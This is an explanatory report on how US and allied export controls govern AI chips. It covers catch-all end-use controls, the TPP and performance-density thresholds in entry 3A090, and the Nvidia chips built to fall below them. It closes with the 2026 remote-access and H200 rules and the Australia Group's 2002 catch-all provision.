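# Catch-all end-use controls and listed performance thresholds for AI chips

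## How an export control decides that a chip needs a license

An export control is a law that requires a company to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most export controls concern weapons and dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. The chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models are dual-use items, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, sets out these restrictions in its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

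A government can require a license for any chip faster than a stated threshold. It can also require one based on the buyer and the intended use, which lets it control goods too ordinary to be listed. US law uses both methods for AI chips, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 combines them for companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

### One sale, from order to delivery

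Suppose a US server maker receives an order in December 2026 for 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips from a data-center company in Malaysia. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the part of the regulations that explains exporters' duties, lists five facts that determine what the seller must do. Together they answer three questions: what the item is, where it is going, and who will use it for what.

The seller first looks up the chip in the Commerce Control List, the US version of a control list, which is a published list of items, defined by technical parameters, that need a license. The entry for AI chips contains a listed threshold, a performance value above which a chip is controlled. The main US measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, far above the threshold. The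 seller classifies the chip itself, though BIS must classify an item for any exporter that asks. If the seller misclassifies the chip on its own, the license requirement still applies. An item under US jurisdiction that matches no entry is classified as EAR99.

The seller next checks the destination. For most listed goods, the seller uses the Country Chart, a table in which an X means that goods controlled for a given reason need a license for a given country. For AI chips, the regulations name the destinations in their text, and Malaysia is a recent addition. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule requires a license for specified advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The US government sees a raised risk of diversion in these countries, meaning that an item, or the use of it, goes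 to someone other than the declared and permitted user. The requirement does not apply if the end user has a US parent and the parties file monthly reports. This buyer has no US parent, so the seller needs a license. In October, BIS would not have required one based on the destination.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to send AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), companies became unsure of this requirement in 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce a broader set of chip rules from the previous administration, so BIS restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026.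 Quartz (2026) reported that the uncertainty concerned whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia could acquire high-end chips.

Suppose instead that the buyer is Malaysian-owned but plans to rent the chips to a company in Shenzhen. The November rule requires a license when the seller knows that the chips are going to a data center that will give such a customer access to more than 12 million of aggregate TPP (the TPP of all the chips added together), or about 760 H200s. The Shenzhen company would stay under the limit if it rented 700 H200s and no other chips, but 800 would put it over.

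If the seller needs a license, it checks whether the regulations offer a license exception, a standing permission for certain transactions, and applies to BIS if they do not. It then files an electronic declaration with the license number and the item's classification, puts a statement about the permitted destination on the shipping papers, and keeps its records for five years. Under most export rules, the seller's work is largely over at that point. The November rule also covers later changes of use. If the Malaysian company first serves local banks and two years later switches to the Shenzhen customer, it must get BIS's authorization for the chips it has already installed.

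### End-use controls, catch-alls and their triggers

The rule on rented computing power is an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what an item will be used for or who will use it. A catch-all control is an end-use control that also covers items on no control list. The November rule covers only listed chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, so it is not a catch-all. Many older US end-use rules are catch-alls. Unless their text says otherwise, BIS applies them to everything under US jurisdiction, including EAR99 items.

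The European Union works the same way. Its dual-use regulation of 2021 has a control list, Annex I, and beside it a set of clauses for unlisted items. As EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, summarizes them, an exporter needs authorization for an unlisted item intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a component of military goods that left the EU without permission. (American compliance offices sometimes use "catch-all" differently. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, for one, applies the word to EAR99, the basket of unlisted items, which is a classification and imposes no license requirement by itself.)

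Unlike a published list, which applies to everyone, a catch-all control requires a license only when one of two events triggers it. One trigger is the exporter's knowledge of the prohibited use. BIS's definition of knowledge, quoted in a 2004 notice, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the November rule uses the same definition. Some European countries go further and require a license when the exporter has grounds for suspicion. A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) includes Ireland, Italy and Austria among them, but not Germany, France or the Netherlands.

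Exporters traditionally have not had to investigate their customers very hard. BIS's guidance allows a seller to rely on what the customer tells it unless there is a "red flag", such as a customer who declines installation that the price already includes, or who orders 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. A red flag obliges the seller to inquire, and the seller may not deliberately stay ignorant, for instance by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing end use. National Law Review reports that under the November rule, BIS also expects the seller to obtain and keep records of how the foreign data center checks its own customers, and treats a data center's failure to supply enough information as a red flag.

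Under a notice trigger, an exporter needs a license because the government has told it so. In the United States, BIS can do this by sending a particular company an "is informed" letter. Bird & Bird's *New EU Export Controls* describes a similar EU clause for goods that a member state has put on its own national list, and notes that the exporter has no duty to investigate until the authority contacts it. Notice saves the exporter from guessing, but the drawback is that the government must first find out about the suspect end use. Many laws therefore also use a trigger based on what the exporter knows, and some combine the two. *Australia Group Concludes New Chem-Bio Control Measures* (Brugger, 2002) reports that, under the version the Australia Group adopted in 2002, an exporter that is aware of a weapons use must tell its government, which then decides whether to control the export.

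### A license requirement is not a ban

Catch-all controls impose a license requirement, which is a legal duty to get permission before exporting, though summaries often wrongly describe them as a duty to stop exports. Officials decide the application under the license review policy, a published standard. The policy may be a presumption of denial, which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on its facts. When exporters ask for advice, BIS will say whether a transaction needs a license or whether a license is likely to be granted, and it treats these as separate questions.

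A government can change how it reviews license applications without changing which chips need a license. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for the H200 and comparable chips. Sellers still needed a license to send them to China, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The review policy has its own performance thresholds, since case-by-case review applies only to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The applicant must also certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume shipped to US customers, and must name remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

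The review policy matters because a presumption of denial is close to a ban. Few sellers will apply for a license they expect to be denied, and BIS forecast 100 more applications a year once it had dropped the presumption. However, it kept the presumption for companies outside China with Chinese parents. An H200 bound for a Chinese company's data center in Shanghai could therefore get case-by-case review, while the same chip bound for that company's subsidiary in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial, even though the license requirement covered both. The two main license requirements in the November rule, for rented computing power and for the five new destinations, carry case-by-case review.

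### Supplier groups and the states outside them

One country's export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same item next door. Governments therefore coordinate through supplier groups, informal bodies of exporting states that agree common control lists and guidelines without a treaty. There are four main ones:

- The Australia Group deals with materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.
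- The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with nuclear material and equipment, and with dual-use goods that could help a country build a bomb.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime deals with missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and with their parts.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement deals with conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, electronics and computers among them, which makes it the closest of the four to AI chips.

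The Australia Group shows how loose such a body can be. It began in 1985, after a United Nations mission investigated Iraq's use of chemical weapons and several governments responded with inconsistent export licensing rules, which buyers could evade by choosing where to buy. NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* lists 43 participants, which decide by consensus and take on no legally binding obligations. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) opens with a template statement that "The Government of xxx" has decided to act in accordance with the guidelines. Each government fills in its own name and applies them through its own law. The guidelines are also meant not to impede ordinary trade, and NTI notes that members refuse an export only when they have a particular concern about its diversion to weapons.

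An excluded state doesn't belong to a supplier group but is subject to its members' controls. China and Pakistan, for example, are outside the Australia Group. To join, a state must meet published criteria and then get the agreement of every existing participant. According to the WTO, the criteria include making, exporting or transshipping the controlled items. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says a state can also declare itself an "adherent" and follow the group's lists and guidelines without taking part.

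A country can belong to some of the four export control groups and not others. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, India belongs to every group except that one, and Pakistan belongs to none. Membership also doesn't predict how the United States treats a country over AI chips, because the United States set its chip thresholds itself rather than through Wassenaar. Russia participates in Wassenaar but is in Country Group D:5. Brazil belongs to the nuclear and missile groups but has been one of the five new license destinations since November 2026.

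### Why AI chips are hard to control either way

Export controls work best on things with few uses and few buyers, such as centrifuges for enriching uranium, but AI chips have many of both. The same H200 can train a model for a weapons laboratory or an online shop, and no performance figure distinguishes the two uses. The November rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems. These systems suggest products or content based on things like past purchases and search history (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). The exception is needed only because ordinary internet companies use the same hardware that worries BIS.

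A large AI data center holds tens of thousands of chips, and officials cannot follow each one. The January 2026 policy requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment to China, but the laboratory may check a sample from each batch rather than every chip. Trade statistics help only a little. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank among the top ten importers of AI chips as US controls on China tightened. Smuggling into China and lawful data centers with Chinese customers would explain that pattern equally well. The article suggests that smuggling probably accounts for some of it and lawful data centers for most.

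The third difficulty is that chips, unlike a drum of chemicals, can be used from far away. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), remote access generally means renting the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips, the software or the technology. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company that could not buy an H200 could therefore, apparently, rent one in Johor. A control list does not prevent this, because the chip itself went to its declared destination.

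These difficulties affect the two kinds of control unequally. Anyone can read a threshold in advance, so an engineer in Shenzhen can check a chip against it as easily as an official in Washington can. That matters to a state that had no part in writing it. But a designer can also use the threshold to build a chip that falls just below it. BIS had to redraw its first threshold after only a year. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS dropped the speed of the connections between chips as a parameter, adopted performance density (TPP divided by chip area) instead, and created a "gray zone" of chips that fall below the new threshold but still require notification.

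A catch-all is much harder to design around than a performance threshold because it applies to the use, whatever the item's specifications. Its weakness is that somebody has to know the use, and an official often has to judge it, so neither the seller nor the buyer's government can be sure in advance whether a sale needs a license. Legal scholars call this trade-off the choice between rules and standards. The November 2026 rule includes a numerical limit, 12 million TPP, in an end-use control. This could combine the predictability of a threshold with the reach of a catch-all, or it could give the customer a figure to stay under while the seller still has to find out who the customer is.

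## Listed performance thresholds for AI chips

The US threshold for AI chips is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. BIS wrote the entry in October 2022, rewrote it a year later and added memory chips to it in December 2024. After each of the first two versions, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sold models in China that fell just outside the entry's limits.

### How BIS measures a chip

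Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. TPP is a count of these operations, weighted by the length of the numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because data sheets normally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an exporter can usually use the speed listed there. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. Many AI chips can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the formula didn't multiply by bit length, such a chip's score would depend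 on which of the two speeds the manufacturer advertised.

The data sheet for the H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. At 8 bits, the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same TPP. When the results differ, the exporter must use the highest.

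The second measure relates this speed to the size of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The H100's die is 814 square millimeters, giving a performance density of about 19.4. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area, so a designer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding memory or cheap dies with older, planar transistors to the package.

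### The 2022 test, and the A800 and H800

The first version of the entry used neither measure in its present form. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license for China if it met two conditions from 21 October 2022:

- It could exchange data with other chips, working memory aside, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting all its inputs and outputs in both directions.
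- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, came to 4,800 or more.

The rule had separate ways to count the operations of ordinary digital processors, circuits that imitate neurons, analog chips (which have no bit length, so BIS multiplied their speed by 8) and chips that mix these. The rule's two thresholds nearly match the specifications of Nvidia's 2020 flagship, the A100, which has 600 GB/s links to other chips and scores 4,992.

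Including link speed made some sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow links is less useful to them. But a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing one. It reduced the A100's link speed to 400 GB/s and sold that version in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100, whose links run at 900 GB/s, to make the H800. Both kept the full processing speed of the originals, which in the H800's case was more than three times the threshold.

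IFP, a US think tank that argued in April 2025 for tighter chip controls, notes that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months, from March 2023 until the US government told Nvidia on 23 October to stop exporting it. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model in under two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million. DeepSeek's engineers evidently worked around the chip's slower links, and BIS had not required a reduction in its processing speed.

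### The 2023 test

BIS said it rewrote the entry because chips below the old parameters were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", Export Compliance Daily reported. The new entry dropped link speed as a criterion and required a license for any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which covered the A800 and the H800.

If the rule had set a threshold only on TPP, a company could have avoided it by splitting a fast chip into several slower ones and selling more of them. The performance density threshold is meant to prevent this. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, well under the 4,800 threshold, but it would also have half the area, so its density would stay at about 6. The new entry requires a license for chips with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600, so each half would still need one. A designer would have to cut the A100 into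 four pieces, each with a TPP of 1,248, to fall below 1,600.

For data-center chips, the full set of bands is:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | A license |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A license |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | A license, or an exception |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | A license, or an exception |

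The exception in the last two rows is called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter that wants to use it for China or another country in Group D:5 must notify BIS before shipping. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall under the entry only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, and they qualify for the same exception. BIS needed this provision because gaming hardware had reached the threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, has a TPP of about 5,300.

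The 2022 test had applied to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the new test to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, to make it harder to route chips to China through them. Applications for countries outside Group D:5 got a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company was based in a D:5 country or Macau.

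### The H20

The new thresholds took effect on 17 November 2023. Eight days earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had published an article on Nvidia's next chips for China, including the H20. IFP gives the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368.

Nvidia reportedly built the H20 on the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100, with most of the processing power removed. On that assumption its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, and it escapes each band in turn:

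- Under 3A090.a.1 it would need a TPP of 4,800, about twice what it has.
- Under 3A090.a.2 its TPP is high enough, but its density is less than half of the required 5.92.
- Under 3A090.b.1 its density is within the band, but its TPP is 32 short of the required 2,400.
- Under 3A090.b.2 its TPP is high enough, but its density is below 3.2.

The H20 would have fallen into the third band if it had been 1.4 percent faster, and into the fourth if its die had been smaller than 740 square millimeters. These margins are so narrow that they seem deliberate.

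The three generations of chips compare as follows, using the manufacturer's published or widely reported figures:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | License for China under the 2022 test? | Under the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

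The H20's TPP is 15 percent of the H100's. Yet IFP, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that the H20 is about 20 percent faster at inference (running a trained model). The H20 is faster because of its memory. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory but does very little arithmetic on each one.

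A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, all of which a chip must read from memory to generate each token. The H20's memory reportedly delivers 4,000 GB/s, so each reading takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per parameter, takes the H20 half a millisecond. An H100 does it in less than a tenth of a millisecond, but its memory delivers only 3,350 GB/s, so each reading takes about 21 milliseconds. The H20 therefore generates tokens about 20 percent faster, and the H100's extra processing power goes unused.

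The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can read the parameters once for a whole batch of users, but each additional user requires more arithmetic. On the figures above, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at around 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. This calculation leaves out the stored text of each user's conversation, which the chip also has to read and which favors the H20. So the 20 percent figure probably holds for small batches, but a busy data center could get more out of an H100. Training resembles a very large batch because the chip processes long stretches of text together, so the H20 is much weaker than the H100 for training.

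BIS was concerned with training when it chose its parameters. IFP argues that this focus is outdated because developers now use inference to make frontier models as well as to run them. They use it to generate training data, to do reinforcement learning, and to let models reason for longer before answering. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. Even in raw processing power, that order equals roughly 200,000 H100s. The entry did not require a license for any of them, and the US government instead stopped the sales that month by writing to Nvidia.

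### The 2024 control on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had by then started to control memory, though not in a way that affected the H20. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added these stacks to the entry as paragraph 3A090.c, because advanced AI models need their capacity and bandwidth. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply with the HBM provisions from 31 December.

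A stack of high-bandwidth memory needs a license if its memory bandwidth density (its bandwidth divided by its area) exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter. This threshold was low enough to cover the stacks in production when it was set. The control mainly affects Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which can design processors but have trouble getting memory for them.

The control covers HBM sold on its own but not HBM already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company therefore needed a license to buy the memory alone, but until April 2025 it could buy the same kind of memory inside an H20 without one. IFP proposed two fixes. BIS could control any data-center chip that contains controlled HBM, which would let it reuse an existing threshold. Or it could add memory bandwidth as a third parameter alongside TPP and performance density, which would be easier to adjust later.

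### The January 2026 rule and the H200

In January 2026, BIS adopted a memory bandwidth limit to decide which chips could get easier treatment. Chips for China get case-by-case review only if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

The rule names two products as examples, and both fall below its limits. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,832, the same as the H100, and 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which puts it about a quarter below both limits. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS seems to have picked 21,000 as the first round number above the MI325X's TPP. The next generation of chips is well above the limits. Nvidia's B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

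The government had also decided to allow sales of the H200 before BIS published a general description that fits it. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported President Trump's decision, which came with a 25 percent surcharge, on 9 December 2025. The BIS rule appeared on 15 January 2026.

An applicant has to make nine certifications to get case-by-case review. The BIS text requires these commitments, among others:

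- Exports to China will not delay any order from a US customer or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States.
- The chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and no prohibited party will get remote access to them.
- If the Chinese buyer rents out computing power, nobody will pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a finished model) to users that the application does not name, unless BIS agrees.
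- The applicant will describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers.

The laboratory that tests the chips must be headquartered in the United States, test them there and have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. Case-by-case review is also available only for exports from the United States. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and a seller that shipped them directly from there to Shanghai would face a presumption of denial.

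The regulation caps a seller's exports of a product to China and Macau at half the aggregate TPP it has shipped to US customers of that product since launch. A chip made only for China, like the H20, has no US customers, so its cap is zero. The rule's summary also limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't get case-by-case review for another chip made only for China, though it could still try to design one below the listed thresholds.

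Very few H200s have reached China so far. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell one there (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). A day later, Nvidia announced a license to export a small number, subject to US inspection and a 25 percent duty (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China*, 2026). By mid-March, Nvidia had licenses for "many customers in China" and was restarting production, according to its chief executive (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China*, 2026).

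By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. None of the chips had arrived because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Benzinga's *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China* reports that the first deliveries had come by July, when Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler spoke of "minimal exports" in testimony.

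If all ten companies bought their full allowance, they would get 750,000 chips with nearly four times the combined TPP of the H20 order that the United States stopped in 2025. For now, the Chinese government's restrictions limit sales more than the American threshold does.

### What a published threshold does well

Anyone with a data sheet and a calculator can check a chip against the line, without knowing the customer or having access to US intelligence. The formula is also the same for Nvidia, AMD and any newcomer, whereas a government letter binds only the company that receives it. (The January 2026 rule departs from this somewhat, since each seller's allowance depends on its own US sales.)

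After the 2022 rule, exporters complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", and that programmable chips have no fixed speed to put into the formula. The 2022 text also took the bit length from whichever input or output was longest, which raised the score of any chip that multiplies short numbers and stores the result as a long one. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and wrote the total processing performance (TPP) formula with help from a technical committee of industry experts. Some sellers still can't use the formula. A foundry may not know how fast a customer's design will run, so BIS has a separate test for foundries that counts transistors.

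Thresholds have also worked better than the list of workarounds suggests. Nvidia had to give up 85 percent of the H100's processing power to get the H20 under the threshold, and the H20 still used a full-sized die. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

### Where it fails

The H800 and the H20 were both designed to fall below the thresholds. The H800's slower links made it only slightly less useful to developers, whereas the H20 lost most of its value for training but almost none for small-batch inference. A threshold's effectiveness seems to depend on whether BIS measures the kind of performance buyers need, and those needs change.

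The range of products a performance threshold covers changes over time, even if nobody tries to evade the rule. In 2022 a score of 4,800 described the best chip of the previous generation. A year later a gaming card exceeded it. The United States had already had the same problem with ordinary computers. In a comment on the 2022 rule, one exporter mentioned that an older threshold for computers was about to rise from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops", another measure of processing speed. If BIS leaves a threshold unchanged, the threshold slowly comes to cover ordinary products, but raising it means permitting chips that BIS was refusing the year before.

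A threshold also applies regardless of who will use the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly intended this. In 2022 it argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research had made it hard to tell which goods would end up in weapons programs, and that this weakened controls that rely on the exporter's knowledge. Controlling the chip itself avoids the need to determine its end use. The drawback is that a civilian sale needs the same license as a military one, while a sale of 1.3 million chips just below the threshold needs no license under entry 3A090, which applies to each chip individually.

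### How fast BIS can update it

BIS has revised its performance thresholds in response to chips designed around them, but slowly. Nearly 13 months passed between the first set of thresholds and the second, during which Nvidia sold the A800 and then the H800. The H20 needed no license based on its performance for 17 months after the 2023 thresholds took effect, and BIS then restricted it by letter without changing the thresholds. The control on HBM came nearly six months after news of the plan leaked, by IFP's account, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

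BIS issued the January 2026 rule only five weeks after the president's announcement. The rule loosened the policy for existing chips, so BIS had no new design to anticipate, but the speed still suggests that legal procedure isn't the main obstacle. BIS can legally issue these rules without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments, as it also did in 2022 and 2023. The slow steps are noticing that a new chip matters, agreeing on a parameter that covers it without covering too much else, and deciding to give up the sales. IFP proposes to address the first two with a government team of engineers who would follow AI research and warn officials before the orders arrive.

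In 2023, several exporters asked BIS for more consultation and longer notice so that they could study new rules before having to comply. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment and parts.

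## The Australia Group's catch-all provision of 2002

The Australia Group has also had to change its thresholds. At a meeting in Paris from 3 to 6 June 2002, its members lowered the threshold for fermenters, the tanks in which drug companies and weapons programs grow microbes, from 100 liters to 20. A buyer could respond by ordering 19-liter fermenters, but at the same meeting the members adopted a catch-all provision that lets a government require a license for those too. According to the Australia Group's *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, no supplier group had put a catch-all in its public guidelines before.

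### What the members agreed to

Acronym's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures* (2002) reproduces the guidelines in full. One part is for any government that wants to follow them and deals mostly with listed items. Another part is only for the group's members, and in 2002 it contained the catch-all. Each member agreed to put two rules into its regulations:

- If the government informs an exporter that an unlisted item may be intended, in whole or in part, for use in connection with chemical or biological weapons activities, the exporter needs authorization (a license) to send it.
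- If an exporter is aware that an unlisted item is intended to contribute to such activities, it must notify the government, which decides whether to require authorization.

The rule for informed exporters is a notice trigger. The rule for aware exporters is weaker than the knowledge trigger in US law, because the exporter's knowledge creates only a duty to report. A government can act when an item "may be" intended for weapons, but under this text an exporter has to report only when it is aware that the item is, not when it merely suspects so. This division makes some sense because governments have intelligence services and most equipment dealers don't, but a government may never hear of an order that only the dealer found odd.

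The provision requires a license for an export when somebody intends to use the item in a chemical or biological weapons program. Popular summaries describe it instead as a duty to halt every export that a buyer could use in such a program, which would include almost any laboratory equipment. Brugger correctly wrote in 2002 that members must be able to regulate the exports it covers, though he too described them as goods that an importer "could" use for weapons.

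The guidelines commit members to refuse an export of a listed item if they judge that the buyer intends it for a weapons program or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. The guidelines contain no matching commitment for unlisted items. A government that believed an unlisted pump was going to a nerve-gas factory would still have a duty to stop the export, because the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, to which every member belongs, forbid it to assist chemical or biological weapons programs.

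In the 2015 version of its guidelines, the Australia Group moved both rules into the part for all governments, so a country that adopts the guidelines without joining the group also accepts the catch-all. The group had created a formal procedure for such countries in 2014, as Brockmann explains in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), and Kazakhstan was the first to use it, in 2015.

### Why a list was not enough

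In its twentieth-anniversary booklet, the Australia Group (2005) recalls that Iraq obtained many of the materials for its chemical weapons through legitimate trade. Governments first responded with lists of controlled chemicals, which kept growing. Until March 1991 the United States controlled exports of 11 precursors (chemicals that react to form a weapon) to most of the world. It then raised the number to 50. By 2005 the group's common list had 63.

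The equipment lists had gaps similar to those in the AI chip thresholds. In the 2005 edition, a reaction vessel needed a license if it held more than 100 liters and less than 20,000, and if every surface touching the chemicals was made of a listed corrosion-resistant material, such as glass, titanium, or an alloy with more than 25 percent nickel and 20 percent chromium. Ordinary stainless steel contains far less nickel, so a stainless-steel vessel of any size was unlisted. A 90-liter glass-lined vessel was also unlisted because it was too small. A weapons program could therefore avoid the entry by using stainless steel and accepting faster corrosion, or by running several small vessels side by side.

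A list of individual parts can also fail to cover a complete factory. In the late 1980s, Brockmann writes, it emerged that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The guidelines therefore include a separate warning against selling a whole plant of any size for making a chemical or biological agent or a listed precursor.

Western officials told Brugger that the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed also gave the group impetus to finish the new measures, some of which had been under discussion for over a year. The older lists covered what an army would want, but "a terrorist doesn't need to get the worst of the worst," said one official, explaining why the group had lowered the fermenter threshold and extended its list of toxins from 11 to 19. His argument supports a catch-all even more strongly, since nobody can list every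 crude way to make a poison. But terrorism probably explains the timing of the catch-all better than its content, because most members already had one in national law and a US official expected the provision mainly to make newer members catch up.

### The American and European models

The United States had adopted a catch-all for chemical and biological weapons a decade before the Australia Group did. President George H. W. Bush ordered new export controls in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and his administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December. The White House noted that exporters already needed licenses for items with a possible use in nuclear weapons. The initiative extended this idea to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. The White House also announced that Bush had approved several pending applications to sell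 high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, but required safeguards to keep them in peaceful civilian use.

The US catch-all came into force later than its announcement suggests. On 7 March 1991, a week after the Gulf War ended, the White House (1991) presented regulations for exporters who "know or are informed" that they are assisting a foreign weapons program, and cited Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons against Iraqi citizens. The government published the catch-all for comment on 13 March, and Bush's *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (1991) still described it as a proposal in June. Two companion rules, on precursors and on equipment, had taken effect at once. By May 1992 all three were in force and officials had used them, according to Bush's *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (1992).

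At the Australia Group's meetings in December 1990 and May 1991, US diplomats urged other members to adopt comparable measures, including end-user controls. By December 1991 every member had controlled all 50 listed precursors or was in the process of doing so, but the group did not agree on a catch-all until 2002.

The 2002 provision closely follows European wording. Article 4 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994) contains the same two rules in nearly the same words, including the phrase "whether or not it is expedient". The regulation dates from 19 December 1994 and applied from 1 July 1995, four months later than planned because of a delay in publication. All 15 countries in the EU in 2002 belonged to the Australia Group, so nearly half of the group's 33 members already had the clause in their law, under a successor regulation.

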